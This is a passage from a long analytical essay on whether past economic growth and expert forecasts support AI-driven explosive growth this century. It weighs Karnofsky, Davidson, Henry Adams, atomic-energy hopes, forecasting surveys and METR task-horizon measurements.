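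Karnofsky concludes that expectations were probably too high before 1973, but that this does not justify a massive burden of proof on careful estimates today. Muehlhauser's evidence supports Karnofsky in rejecting the claim that experts have always said AI was just around the corner, but it is less reassuring about researchers' judgement. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years and another 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years. On most definitions of human-level intelligence, well over half the respondents were too early. Muehlhauser admits he is not sure he would have seen through the optimism of the time.

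Predictions that human-level AI would arrive by 2000 were wrong whether it arrives in 2060 or never does, so their failure gives little reason to think it will not arrive this century. It does weaken the argument for transformative AI that relies on researchers' predictions of when it will arrive, much as the growth record weakens one argument against transformative AI.

The failures do show that the problem was harder than the pioneers thought, and Davidson's rule can be used to calculate how much they should lower the estimated chance of success. Under his central assumptions, 64 years without success lower the chance of success in the next year from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Someone who began with the pioneers' confidence should have lowered their estimate far more. If they started at 1 in 20, the same 64 years would lower it to 1 in 84.

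People have also been wrong by expecting too little. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews describes several acquaintances who staked their careers on AI becoming enormously important. He thought it was a bad bet at the time, but now says it succeeded more than he could have imagined. Their success is a reason to listen to them, but correctly predicting that AI would matter a great deal is easier than correctly predicting whether it will match the Industrial Revolution by 2100.

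## Why unusual growth does not point to AI in particular

The series behind Karnofsky's long chart contains only years and estimates of world output, with no data on technology. Someone who extends the line upwards is forecasting more output, and needs other evidence to say what would cause it.

The shape of the economic growth curve does not point to AI in particular, because many other quantities have the same shape. In Do the Math's *Shedding our Fossil Fuel Suit*, Murphy lists population, farm output, mined materials, deforestation and species extinctions among the quantities that look like hockey sticks over the last ten thousand years. He attributes the recent rise in energy use to fossil fuels, which he expects to run out on a similar timescale. He draws on much the same history as Karnofsky but infers a different cause and expects a different future.

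Davidson gives three arguments that AI could drive explosive growth. In two of them, he uses growth theory to work out what would happen if machines replaced workers. The third, his appeal to humility, relies only on the growth record and uses no evidence about AI.

### Two factors

The chance that AI causes a new acceleration this century is a product:

chance of an AI-driven acceleration = chance of an acceleration × chance that AI is the cause, if there is one

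At best, the growth record supplies the first factor, the chance of a transition in a century like this one. Counting past transitions by doublings put that chance at 36%, and counting them by centuries put it at 2%. The second factor is the chance that AI would cause the transition. Suppose someone knows no more about AI than about any other technology. She lists AI, copied minds, genetic enhancement, molecular manufacturing, cheap energy, a larger research workforce and something nobody has thought of, and gives each a one in seven chance. A friend who has followed AI closely gives AI an 80% chance.

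| Chance of an acceleration | Chance that AI is the cause | Product | Likelihood ratio needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 1 in 7 | 5.1% | 18 |
| 36% | 80% | 29% | 2.5 |
| 2% | 1 in 7 | 0.3% | 349 |
| 2% | 80% | 1.6% | 62 |

The two friends can agree on every figure in the growth record and still differ by a factor of more than five.

The two factors are not independent. Suppose someone has good reason, from studying AI, to think it has a 50% chance of speeding up growth this century. Then the chance of an acceleration from any cause must be at least 50%, whatever the count of past doublings implies, and the growth record no longer affects the calculation.

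In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky claims that growth could speed up if people found a way to copy or automate human work, and makes a separate claim that AI is the likely way. According to *The Most Important Century*, the main factor in his dates for AI is the estimated cost of training a brain-sized model. He doesn't derive those dates from the growth chart.

### Henry Adams and the power of coal

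People have linked rapid growth to a technology they favoured before. In *A Law of Acceleration*, the American historian Henry Adams (1904) measured progress by coal. He estimated that the power people got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because a ton yielded three or four times as much power by 1900. As a check, he took the 30,000 horsepower that anyone could hire to cross the ocean in 1905 and halved it for every ten years back to 1835. This gave 234 horsepower, which he considered accurate enough.

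Modern figures support Adams. In Encyclopédie de l'énergie's *World Energy Consumption 1800-2000*, coal use rises from the equivalent of 28 million tonnes of oil in 1840 to 480 million in 1900, about 17-fold. Multiplying that by Adams's estimate of the gain in efficiency gives a 51- to 69-fold increase in useful power, a range that includes the 64-fold increase from six doublings.

He had no such figures for the centuries before 1800 and suggested a doubling every 25 or 50 years, on the grounds that "the period matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted". He answered doubters by pointing out that two generations brought up on John Stuart Mill had expected a stationary period to follow the burst of new power, and had waited fifty years for it.

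Adams associated his curve with a particular technology, radium. Physicists had recently found that radium gave off energy without any visible source, and he took this to mean that power was inexhaustible. He predicted that if progress kept up the pace of the previous hundred years, all Americans still alive in 2000 would be able to "control unlimited power".

Ten more doublings would have multiplied useful power by 1,024 between 1900 and 2000, but world energy use rose only about 8.5-fold. Engines would have had to become about 120 times as efficient to make up the difference, which is physically impossible because the better steam engines of 1900 already turned more than a tenth of their fuel's energy into work. Coal use grew by 4% a year before the First World War but by only 1.2% a year afterwards. Oil and natural gas took over, growing by more than 5% a year. They had supplied less than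 3% of the world's energy in 1900, so Adams could hardly have noticed them in the total.

Part of the trend did last a long time. American energy use per person kept growing by about 2% a year until around 1970, according to a chart from J. Storrs Hall's book *Where Is My Flying Car?*, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Promethean Backlash* (2022). Hall calls this trend the "Henry Adams curve".

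Adams went further in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909). He proposed that the length of each phase of thought, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. A mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, would lead to an electric phase of about seventeen and a half years and then an "ethereal" phase of about four, which would bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted another century, the limit would come in about 2025.

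The result depends on the unit of time. Taking the square root of 300 years gives about seventeen years, but if the same period is measured as 3,600 months, the square root is 60 months, or five years. The last phase was also named after the ether, a substance that physicists had thought carried light and were about to abandon.

A year later Adams applied the second law of thermodynamics to history and argued that modern civilisation was running down. Burich (1987), in *Henry Adams, the Second Law of Thermodynamics, and the Course of History*, reports that most historians have accepted William Jordy's view that Adams was serious but got the science wrong. A few think he was deliberately pushing the scientific determinism of his day to an absurd conclusion. Within six years, Adams had used physics and a sense that history was speeding up to predict both unlimited power and universal decay.

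### Atomic energy in the 1950s

In 1950 President Truman told Congress that the first steps towards atomic power might one day loom larger than the first tools that set people on the road to civilisation. He was suggesting a change bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Four years later Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". He also expected them to know of regional famines only from history and to live far longer, according to the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Lewis Strauss*.

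Strauss was speaking for himself, not for the government. Wellock, a historian at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, points out in *Too Cheap to Meter* that Strauss told his audience he was speculating "as a person". A former commissioner later said nobody had taken the remark very seriously. But Wellock counts it as a prediction of a fission-powered utopia in the foreseeable future.

This time the technology worked, and reactors were soon producing electricity. World economic growth also went on rising until the 1960s. Yet fossil fuels supplied a fairly stable share of the world's electricity, about 60%, from 1900 to 2017, according to Visualizing Energy's *World electricity generation since 1900*. Nuclear power's share peaked at about 17% in the 1990s and then fell. Coal, oil and gas supplied 86% of the world's total energy in 2000 and 82% in 2023, according to Port Economics, Management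 and Policy's *World Energy Consumption, 1965-2024*.

Marginal Revolution says Western democracies developed nuclear power, then lost their nerve and stopped building new plants. Others blame the cost of the plants. On either account, a forecaster in 1954 could have been right that growth was still speeding up and that reactors would work, but wrong about what reactors would do to the economy.

Two failures chosen with hindsight can't show that such forecasts always fail. Gordon Moore's 1965 forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling did very well, but he was extrapolating from data on chips, not on the world economy.

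### The view from 1750

The Industrial Revolution is a fairer test because growth did accelerate. By 1750 Thomas Newcomen's steam engines had been pumping water out of British mines for almost forty years. World output was already growing several times as fast as the farming-era average. An economist with perfect figures could have noticed that growth was unusual and guessed that it would accelerate further.

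An eighteenth-century observer who expected faster growth would have had little reason to name steam as its cause. Most of the growth up to then had come from rising population, so ocean trade or American crops would have looked like better candidates. Even in 1800, coal supplied only about 2% of the world's energy, and wood and other plant matter supplied nearly all the rest. Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) examined why countries grow rich, but its best-known mention of the steam engine is a story about a boy who tied a string to a valve so that he could go and play.

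An engineer might have done better by measuring how much coal an engine burned to lift a given weight of water, and tracking how that figure fell as James Watt and others improved the design. That would have been evidence about steam in particular, which a series of world output does not contain.

### Comparing the candidates

Even if the growth record does not identify a cause, growth theory can narrow the list of candidates. In the models, growth stopped speeding up when extra output no longer led to extra people, who had supplied both labour and ideas. A technology that restarts this acceleration has to let a similar input grow along with output. It also has to arrive by 2100 to matter for a forecast about this century.

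| Candidate | Would it let an input multiply freely? | Could it come this century? |
|---|---|---|
| AI able to do most human work | Yes, both workers and researchers | Disputed |
| Emulated minds | Yes, both workers and researchers | Doubtful without help from AI |
| Genetic enhancement | No, it improves each generation once | Yes, in a modest form |
| Molecular manufacturing | Machines only | Unknown |
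| Cheap energy | Energy only | Possible |
| More researchers from newly rich countries | Only until the supply of people runs out | Already under way |

Karnofsky isolates the property that matters by imagining a machine called the Duplicator, borrowed from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*. It makes an identical copy of any adult who walks in. Each copy costs money, but there is no limit on the number. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for gene editing, could run all the experiments she has no time for, and others could take up physics or computer science. Raising a child takes years and a great deal of effort, but an economy with a Duplicator could make more people as it grew richer. Karnofsky thinks such an economy might double every year or even every month.

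Nobody can build a Duplicator, but a detailed computer simulation of a particular person's brain, called an emulation, would have the same effect. Karnofsky's digital people are mostly emulations. Their owners or employers could copy them, run them faster than a human brain, or make temporary copies for a single job. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of emulations whose economy doubles every month or so. Karnofsky draws on the book but finds it too specific in many places.

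Emulations have an advantage over AI on the first test. A faithful copy of a person could do everything the person could do at a desk, and perhaps control a robot for the rest, so no tasks would be left for humans. Emulations do much worse on the second test. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram is a long way from a working simulation.

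Genetic enhancement is much closer. Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* that choosing the best of ten embryos could raise a child's IQ by about 11.5 points, given better knowledge of the relevant genes than anyone had at the time. But it would take decades to affect research. A child born in 2035 might start doing research in 2060, and there is time for only two or three such generations before 2100. Growing eggs and sperm from embryos in a laboratory could fit several rounds of selection into one generation, but the resulting children would still have to grow up, and a richer economy would not automatically have more of them.

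Molecular manufacturing means building things atom by atom with tiny machines, which might also build copies of themselves. Eric Drexler made the idea famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Such machines would make equipment extremely cheap, but in the production function used earlier, ten times as much capital with the same number of workers raises output only 2.5-fold. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or how accurately such systems would work.

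Cheap energy, which Adams and Strauss hoped for, has a similar weakness. If energy accounts for 8% of spending and becomes free, Jones and Tonetti's weak-links formula, with their value for how easily one thing replaces another, gives a gain in output of about 4%. This leaves out entirely new uses of unlimited power, which interest Hall. But those uses would also need people to design and run them.

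The last candidate is a larger research workforce, which needs no new invention. As China, India and other countries grow richer, more of their people can become scientists and engineers. If the world's research workforce quadruples over the next fifty years, then on the earlier estimate of 0.32 for the returns to research, output per person could grow by about 1.5% a year. That would keep growth near its recent rate for a while, but would not speed it up.

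AI that could do most human work would pass the first test easily. Once a company has trained such a system, another copy costs only the chips and electricity to run it, and the copies can do research as well as ordinary work. This is a good reason to put AI ahead of cheap energy or embryo selection, but it comes entirely from growth theory. Karnofsky acknowledges this on Cold Takes, where he says that if better data showed that past growth did not follow the accelerating pattern, the theoretical case for explosive growth would be unaffected, though he would find the overall case somewhat less solid.

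The comparison is also a little unfair to the other candidates because it assumes that AI will be highly capable. An AI system that can replace nearly every worker passes the test almost by definition, but one that helps people write reports passes it no better than cheap energy does. AI's lead therefore depends on whether the more powerful kind will exist by 2100, and answering that requires evidence about AI itself.

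### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor group AI with electricity and the internet as general-purpose technologies, which change many industries over decades. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will spread through the economy as fast as people and institutions change. They do not mean that AI is unimportant.

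Narayanan and Kapoor separate steps that forecasters often merge. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, some people start using the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. The first step can go very quickly while the last takes decades. Users have good reason to be slow where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed two-thirds of cases when researchers tested it in a hospital. Much of what workers know is not written down, so AI developers have to learn it from use, as the makers of self-driving cars did over years of driving. Some knowledge comes only from experiments on people, which faster computers cannot speed up to their own pace.

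They also distinguish trying a tool from depending on it. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but by one estimate it was used for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now two years old and measure the use of systems much weaker than today's.

The record of earlier technologies is on their side:

| Technology | In commercial use from | Large effect on productivity |
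|---|---|---|
| Steam | 1712 (Newcomen), 1776 (Watt) | Britain, 1850–1870 |
| Electricity | 1882 | American factories, 1920s |
| Computers | 1951 | United States, 1995–2004 |

Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, found that steam added little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a hundred years after Watt's invention. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, explained why electricity took four decades to produce large gains. Factory owners at first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could lay out the building to suit the work. Computers had been in offices for over thirty years when the economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity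 statistics. American productivity growth later rose from about 1.5% a year to nearly 3% for a decade, then fell back.

None of the three produced explosive growth, and only steam was part of a change of growth mode. *Economic Transformations* (Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, 2005) lists 24 general-purpose technologies since the first farmers. Four of them, or 17%, were part of a change as large as transformative AI requires, if we count the domestication of plants and of animals as part of the rise of farming, and the steam engine and the factory system as part of the rise of industry. By that standard, even someone sure that AI is a general-purpose technology should think it unlikely to match the Industrial Revolution.

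But AI could spread slowly and still have a large effect by 2100. If it takes as long as electricity did, counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, its main effect on productivity would come in the 2060s. The technologies behind the Industrial Revolution also spread over decades. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore much stronger against an explosion in the next few years than against transformative AI this century.

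### Whether research makes AI different

The usual answer to the comparison with electricity is that a motor cannot invent a better motor. Karnofsky calls the kind of AI he has in mind PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". In the interview he suggests that it could compress 100,000 years of progress into ten. He thinks automating research would be enough for explosive growth even if people still did much of the work of producing goods.

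By the same estimate of 0.32, a single tenfold increase in research effort would roughly double technology. Once investment caught up, output would be about 3.4 times as large. Spread over twenty years, that would add about six percentage points a year to growth, which would then fall back. To sustain growth of 30% a year with no increase in other labour, research effort would have to keep growing by about 64% a year, doubling every 17 months. The number of human scientists could never grow that fast, but the number of copies of an AI system might, for as long as companies could build enough computers to run them.

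The calculation assumes that a copied AI researcher can fully replace a human researcher with a laboratory. If experiments, clinical trials and construction still take as long as before, they will limit how fast research can progress, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Growth did not explode when researchers gained the printing press, the microscope or the computer, but none of those tools could do a scientist's whole job.

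The two sides are closer on this than their titles suggest. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied that AI was already spreading unusually fast, since doctors and lawyers had begun using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. Later that year, members of the group, which had produced a scenario of very rapid progress called *AI 2027*, wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Narayanan and Kapoor. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until it reaches what they called strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. They still disagree, mainly about whether and when such a system will exist.

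### Rivals that AI might deliver

Another reason to give AI a larger share of the probability is that, if it could do research, it could help invent the other candidates, which would then not really compete with it. Karnofsky expects advanced AI to lead quickly to digital people. If AI systems had worked out how to emulate minds, an acceleration that began with emulated minds would still count as caused by AI.

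In the example with seven equally likely causes, suppose that in half of the cases where something else starts the acceleration, AI able to do research came first and made it possible. AI's share then rises from one in seven to four in seven. If the chance of an acceleration is 36%, the chance that AI causes one, directly or indirectly, rises from about 5% to about 21%.

That is a large change, and it depends entirely on the figure of one half for the chance that such AI comes before its rivals. If emulations or genetically enhanced scientists came first, they might be the ones to build advanced AI, and the credit would then go to them instead. Someone is right to discount the rivals only if they already expect AI that can do research to arrive within decades, and the growth record can't show whether that expectation is correct.

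## What forecasters and economists expect, and where they start

Forecasters of AI's effects have to start from some past period, and surveys sometimes show which one they use. People who expect growth to stay near its present rate mostly start from the industrial era, when growth of a few percent a year was normal. The argument from unusual growth is an objection to starting from that era.

### Growth if AI becomes very capable

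*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast the average annual growth of American output in the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050. The economists' median forecast was 2.5% for both periods, barely above the 2.4% of 2021–2025.

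They also asked about growth in a "rapid" scenario, in which AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. These systems finish years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. Both work as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

| Group | Average chance given to the rapid scenario | Median growth forecast for 2050 | Median forecast for 2050 in the rapid scenario |
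|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 16% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 18% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' 3.5% is lower than the 4.06% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973, and no group's median comes near Davidson's threshold of 30%. But a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of 10% or more in the rapid scenario.

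In this scenario, machines could do most human work, which is close to the case in which growth theory predicts an explosion. Davidson put the chance of an explosion in that case at more than one-third, while the median economist gave growth above 7% only a 10% chance in the scenario. The two conditions differ, however, because the scenario describes what AI can do, and respondents could assume that regulation or slow adoption would limit its use.

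Karger and colleagues also found that, among all the experts, differing views about growth within a given scenario accounted for 26% of the total variance in forecasts for 2050, while differing views about the probability of the rapid scenario accounted for only 0.3%. Most of the rest was each person's own uncertainty. The figures for 2050 probably understate disagreement about AI, because the scenarios stop at 2030, and someone who expects slow progress until then may still expect very powerful AI by 2045. But the pattern is similar for growth in 2030, which avoids this problem. Many of these experts could therefore change their minds about AI and still expect fairly ordinary growth.

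### When experts expect AGI

Forecasts for AI itself are much less conservative. From 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It asked them for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. The survey defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

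According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this an 80% chance. If it happens, the superforecasters' median year is 2047 and the experts' is 2050, with the experts giving a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying the experts' chances by 80% gives rough overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These are close to Karnofsky's 2021 forecast of about even odds by 2060, although he was forecasting transformative AI.

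The same panel compared AI's likely impact by 2040 with that of past technologies. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI would be a "technology of the millennium", like agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would matter as much as the rise of humans, for a combined 35% chance of an impact at least comparable to agriculture's. Expectations had risen among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered in 2025, with a larger rise among the superforecasters.

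These answers fit poorly with the panel's growth forecasts. In February 2026, 231 of its experts answered a shorter version of the survey by Karger and colleagues. Their median forecast for American growth in 2050 was 3%, and the typical expert gave a 10% chance of growth above about 6%. Perhaps they think AI could be as big a change as agriculture without raising measured output much, or expect a surge that ends before 2045. They may also have answered the two questions at different times without comparing their answers. They seem to find double-digit growth extraordinary, but not a change as large as agriculture.

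AI researchers gave similar dates in an earlier survey. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers in October 2023 when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The wording was almost the same as in 2016 and 2022. The median answer for a 50% chance was 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey.

### The 2022 tournament

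In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 169 forecasters, about half of them superforecasters, debated in teams and revised their estimates over four months in 2022. The question on explosive growth was whether, by 2100, world output in any year would exceed the highest previous year's output by more than 15%. This wording excludes growth that only recovers from a collapse. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the median forecast was 2.75% among superforecasters and 19% among experts, who also included specialists in nuclear and biological risks. To reach even odds, the superforecasters would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 35, and the experts would need a ratio of about 4.

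The superforecasters gave a 75% chance that by 2100 Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, so they were not especially doubtful about AI. Even if growth above 15% could happen only in those futures, their 2.75% forecast for such growth would imply a chance of about 3.7% in them (2.75 divided by 75). This is only a rough guide because it divides one median by another, but it is about a tenth of Davidson's estimate, which was for a higher growth threshold.

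### The history behind the numbers

In the 2025–26 survey, superforecasters explained their forecasts mainly by historical growth trends, which no other group gave as a leading reason. Economists also cited past growth, along with ageing populations, trade conflicts, shortages of chips and energy, and the decades it took electricity, cars and personal computers to raise productivity. Several objected that no developed economy had ever sustained double-digit growth, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

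All these comparisons come from the industrial era. Limiting them to "developed" countries also excludes countries such as China, which grew by about 10% a year for decades while it caught up with richer ones. That exclusion is reasonable for a forecast about the United States. But a record of only industrial economies cannot include a change from one growth mode to another, so it provides little evidence of how often such changes happen.

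In the reasons Hadshar collected on the AI questions, the tournament's forecasters disagreed mainly over whether to extrapolate from the impressive models of the previous year or two or to take a "long view" of about 75 years of AI research and its many optimistic predictions. Past economic growth was not among the main arguments on either side. These reasons concern AI rather than the growth question, so they don't show which period the forecasters used for the 2.75%.

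The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that panelists with similar forecasts often disagreed deeply about the reasons for them. For example, some saw the spending on data centres as a financial bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenue without any increase in staff.

### Seventy years or ten thousand

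Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that growth will jump again by 2100, as it did with farming and industry. A jump of that size would take growth from 3% a year to well past 15%. Her estimate depends on how much of the past she uses and how she counts it.

| Record | Past jumps | Chance of another by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Last 70 years | None in about four doublings | Zero, if she simply extends the record |
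| Last 10,000 years, counted in centuries | Two in about 100 centuries | 1.5% |
| Last 10,000 years, counted in doublings | Two in 15 or 16 doublings | About 35% |

The superforecasters' 2.75% is close to the estimate from counting by centuries, and the experts' 19% is between the two long-run figures, though there is no evidence that either group reasoned this way. The zero in the first row is the least defensible answer, because four doublings could easily pass without a jump even if jumps recur.

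But a longer record does not always make explosive growth look more likely. She could instead count the years in which world output grew by more than 15%. There have been none in the last 70 years, and almost certainly none in the last 10,000. Laplace's rule of succession gives a 51% chance of such a year by 2100 if she counts only the last 70 years, and a 0.7% chance if she counts all 10,000. The 51% figure is far too high, for the same reason that Davidson rejected the rule's figure for AGI. Still, the comparison shows that a longer record helps the argument from unusual growth only if she counts changes in the growth rate, because extending a count of explosive years just adds more years without one.

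### How the forecasts have done

Forecasters have often underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. In 2022 the tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave 8.6%. AI systems did it in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The tournament had 172 questions, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have seen a few such surprises.

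In 2022, AI researchers expected AI to be able to write simple Python code by about 2027. A year later, they expected it by 2025. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, AI may already have been able to do it in 2023, and certainly could by 2024.

A more recent forecast concerned the length of the software tasks AI can complete, which the organisation METR measures by how long they take a skilled person. In April 2026, the longest tasks that AI completed with 80% success took people about an hour and a half. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected that time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and its superforecasters expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

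The assumption of steady economic growth has predicted recent growth much better than the curves fitted by Hanson and Roodman, which implied faster world growth by now than has occurred. American growth averaged 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, close to what someone who ignored AI would have predicted.

### Why short-range results settle so little

Neither record is much evidence about growth over a century. Suppose one forecaster sees a 3% chance of growth above 15% by 2100 and another sees a 40% chance. If both spread that chance evenly over the remaining years, the first expects the next 20 years to pass without such growth with 99% probability, and the second with 89%. Twenty years without it would therefore favour the first forecaster by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. Few people expected explosive growth before 2026, so its absence so far is even weaker evidence.

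The benchmark errors are evidence that AI is improving faster than forecasters expected, so forecasters should give the rapid scenario a higher probability and expect AGI sooner. But the economists already assume very capable AI when they forecast growth in the rapid scenario. Even if the median economist became certain of that scenario, their growth forecast for 2050 would rise only from 2.5% to 3.5%. The main dispute is whether such AI would raise growth much further, and nobody can score a forecast about that until such AI exists.

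People with very different long-range views can also be equally accurate about the near term. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

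Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on short-range questions about politics and the economy. Hadshar notes that little evidence shows their skill extends to technical subjects, distant dates or events unlike past ones. The tournament's organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for the long-range questions they rewarded forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. This encourages careful thought, but it cannot correct a mistake the whole group shares.

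### Wording, selection and definitions

Small changes in a question can move the answer by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median year for full automation was 2047 when the question was about every task and 2116 when it was about every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify. After the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' median probability of growth above 15% was 3.8% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100. Those medians cannot both be right, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100.

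Such inconsistencies matter most for small probabilities. Moving from 3% to 3.8% without any new evidence lowers the likelihood ratio needed to reach even odds from 32 to 25.

Organisers can misread answers too. Panelists had predicted what share of the panel would choose a particular scenario, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* treated the result as an ordinary probability. The institute corrected the report after readers pointed out the mistake. Turning individual answers into a single timeline also takes judgement, because analysts have to fit a curve to each person's few estimates and then decide how to combine the curves (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

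The results also depend on who takes part. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who completed it were younger, more often European and less often cited than those invited. Adjusting for experience and region changed the results little, but this could not correct for any difference in interest in AI. Smaller groups' forecasts can be far from the panel medians. For example, the reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) includes a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

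Medians also don't show how much experts disagree. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040 at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

Definitions make the largest difference to these forecasts. The tournament's superforecasters expected "advanced AI" by 2060, defined as a system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn an old Atari game. In the follow-up survey, they gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 there would be AI able to replace human labour cheaply, or to transform the world as profoundly.

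## What measurements of AI add

People who start from different periods of history can still end up agreeing if the evidence about AI itself is strong enough. Suppose two people see the same evidence about AI after starting with different estimates of the chance that growth will accelerate again this century. One starts at 2% because she counts past transitions by centuries, and the other starts at 36% because he counts them by doublings.

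| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | She ends at | He ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 63% |
| 30 | 38% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 99.8% |

With a ratio of 1,000, both are nearly certain that there will be an acceleration, so how they counted no longer matters. With a ratio of 3, she still thinks an acceleration is very unlikely, while he thinks it is more likely than not.

The evidence has to distinguish between two hypotheses. The "normal growth" hypothesis is that AI is another general-purpose technology, like electricity, and growth stays within the range of the last two centuries. The "faster growth" hypothesis is that AI starts a lasting rise in growth to well above that range before 2100. An impressive result favours faster growth only if it would have been less likely under normal growth than under faster growth.

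Tests of what AI can do provide limited evidence about explosive growth, because AI able to do most human work might arrive without speeding up growth. Suppose, roughly following Davidson, that such AI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2100, and that growth has a one-in-three chance of exploding if it does. The chance of an explosion is then about 7%, or odds of 1 to 14. Proof that such AI will arrive would raise the chance to one in three, or odds of 1 to 2, which is a likelihood ratio of only 7. Raising the odds further would take evidence about how AI affects research and the economy.

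### Task horizons

METR pays skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long each task takes them. It then runs AI systems on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how each system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success is 50%.

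*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, steady doubling fits the models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve. A strong feedback loop should eventually produce a roughly hyperbolic curve, so the early data showed fast progress but no sign of such a loop.

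People easily misread these figures. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for newcomers to a project, who are slower than people who know it well. Most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. For this reason, its earlier *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at areas such as self-driving and computer use.

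The same proportional increase in task length is harder for AI systems to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth on METR's chart may come from systems moving through the range between 2 and 30 minutes.

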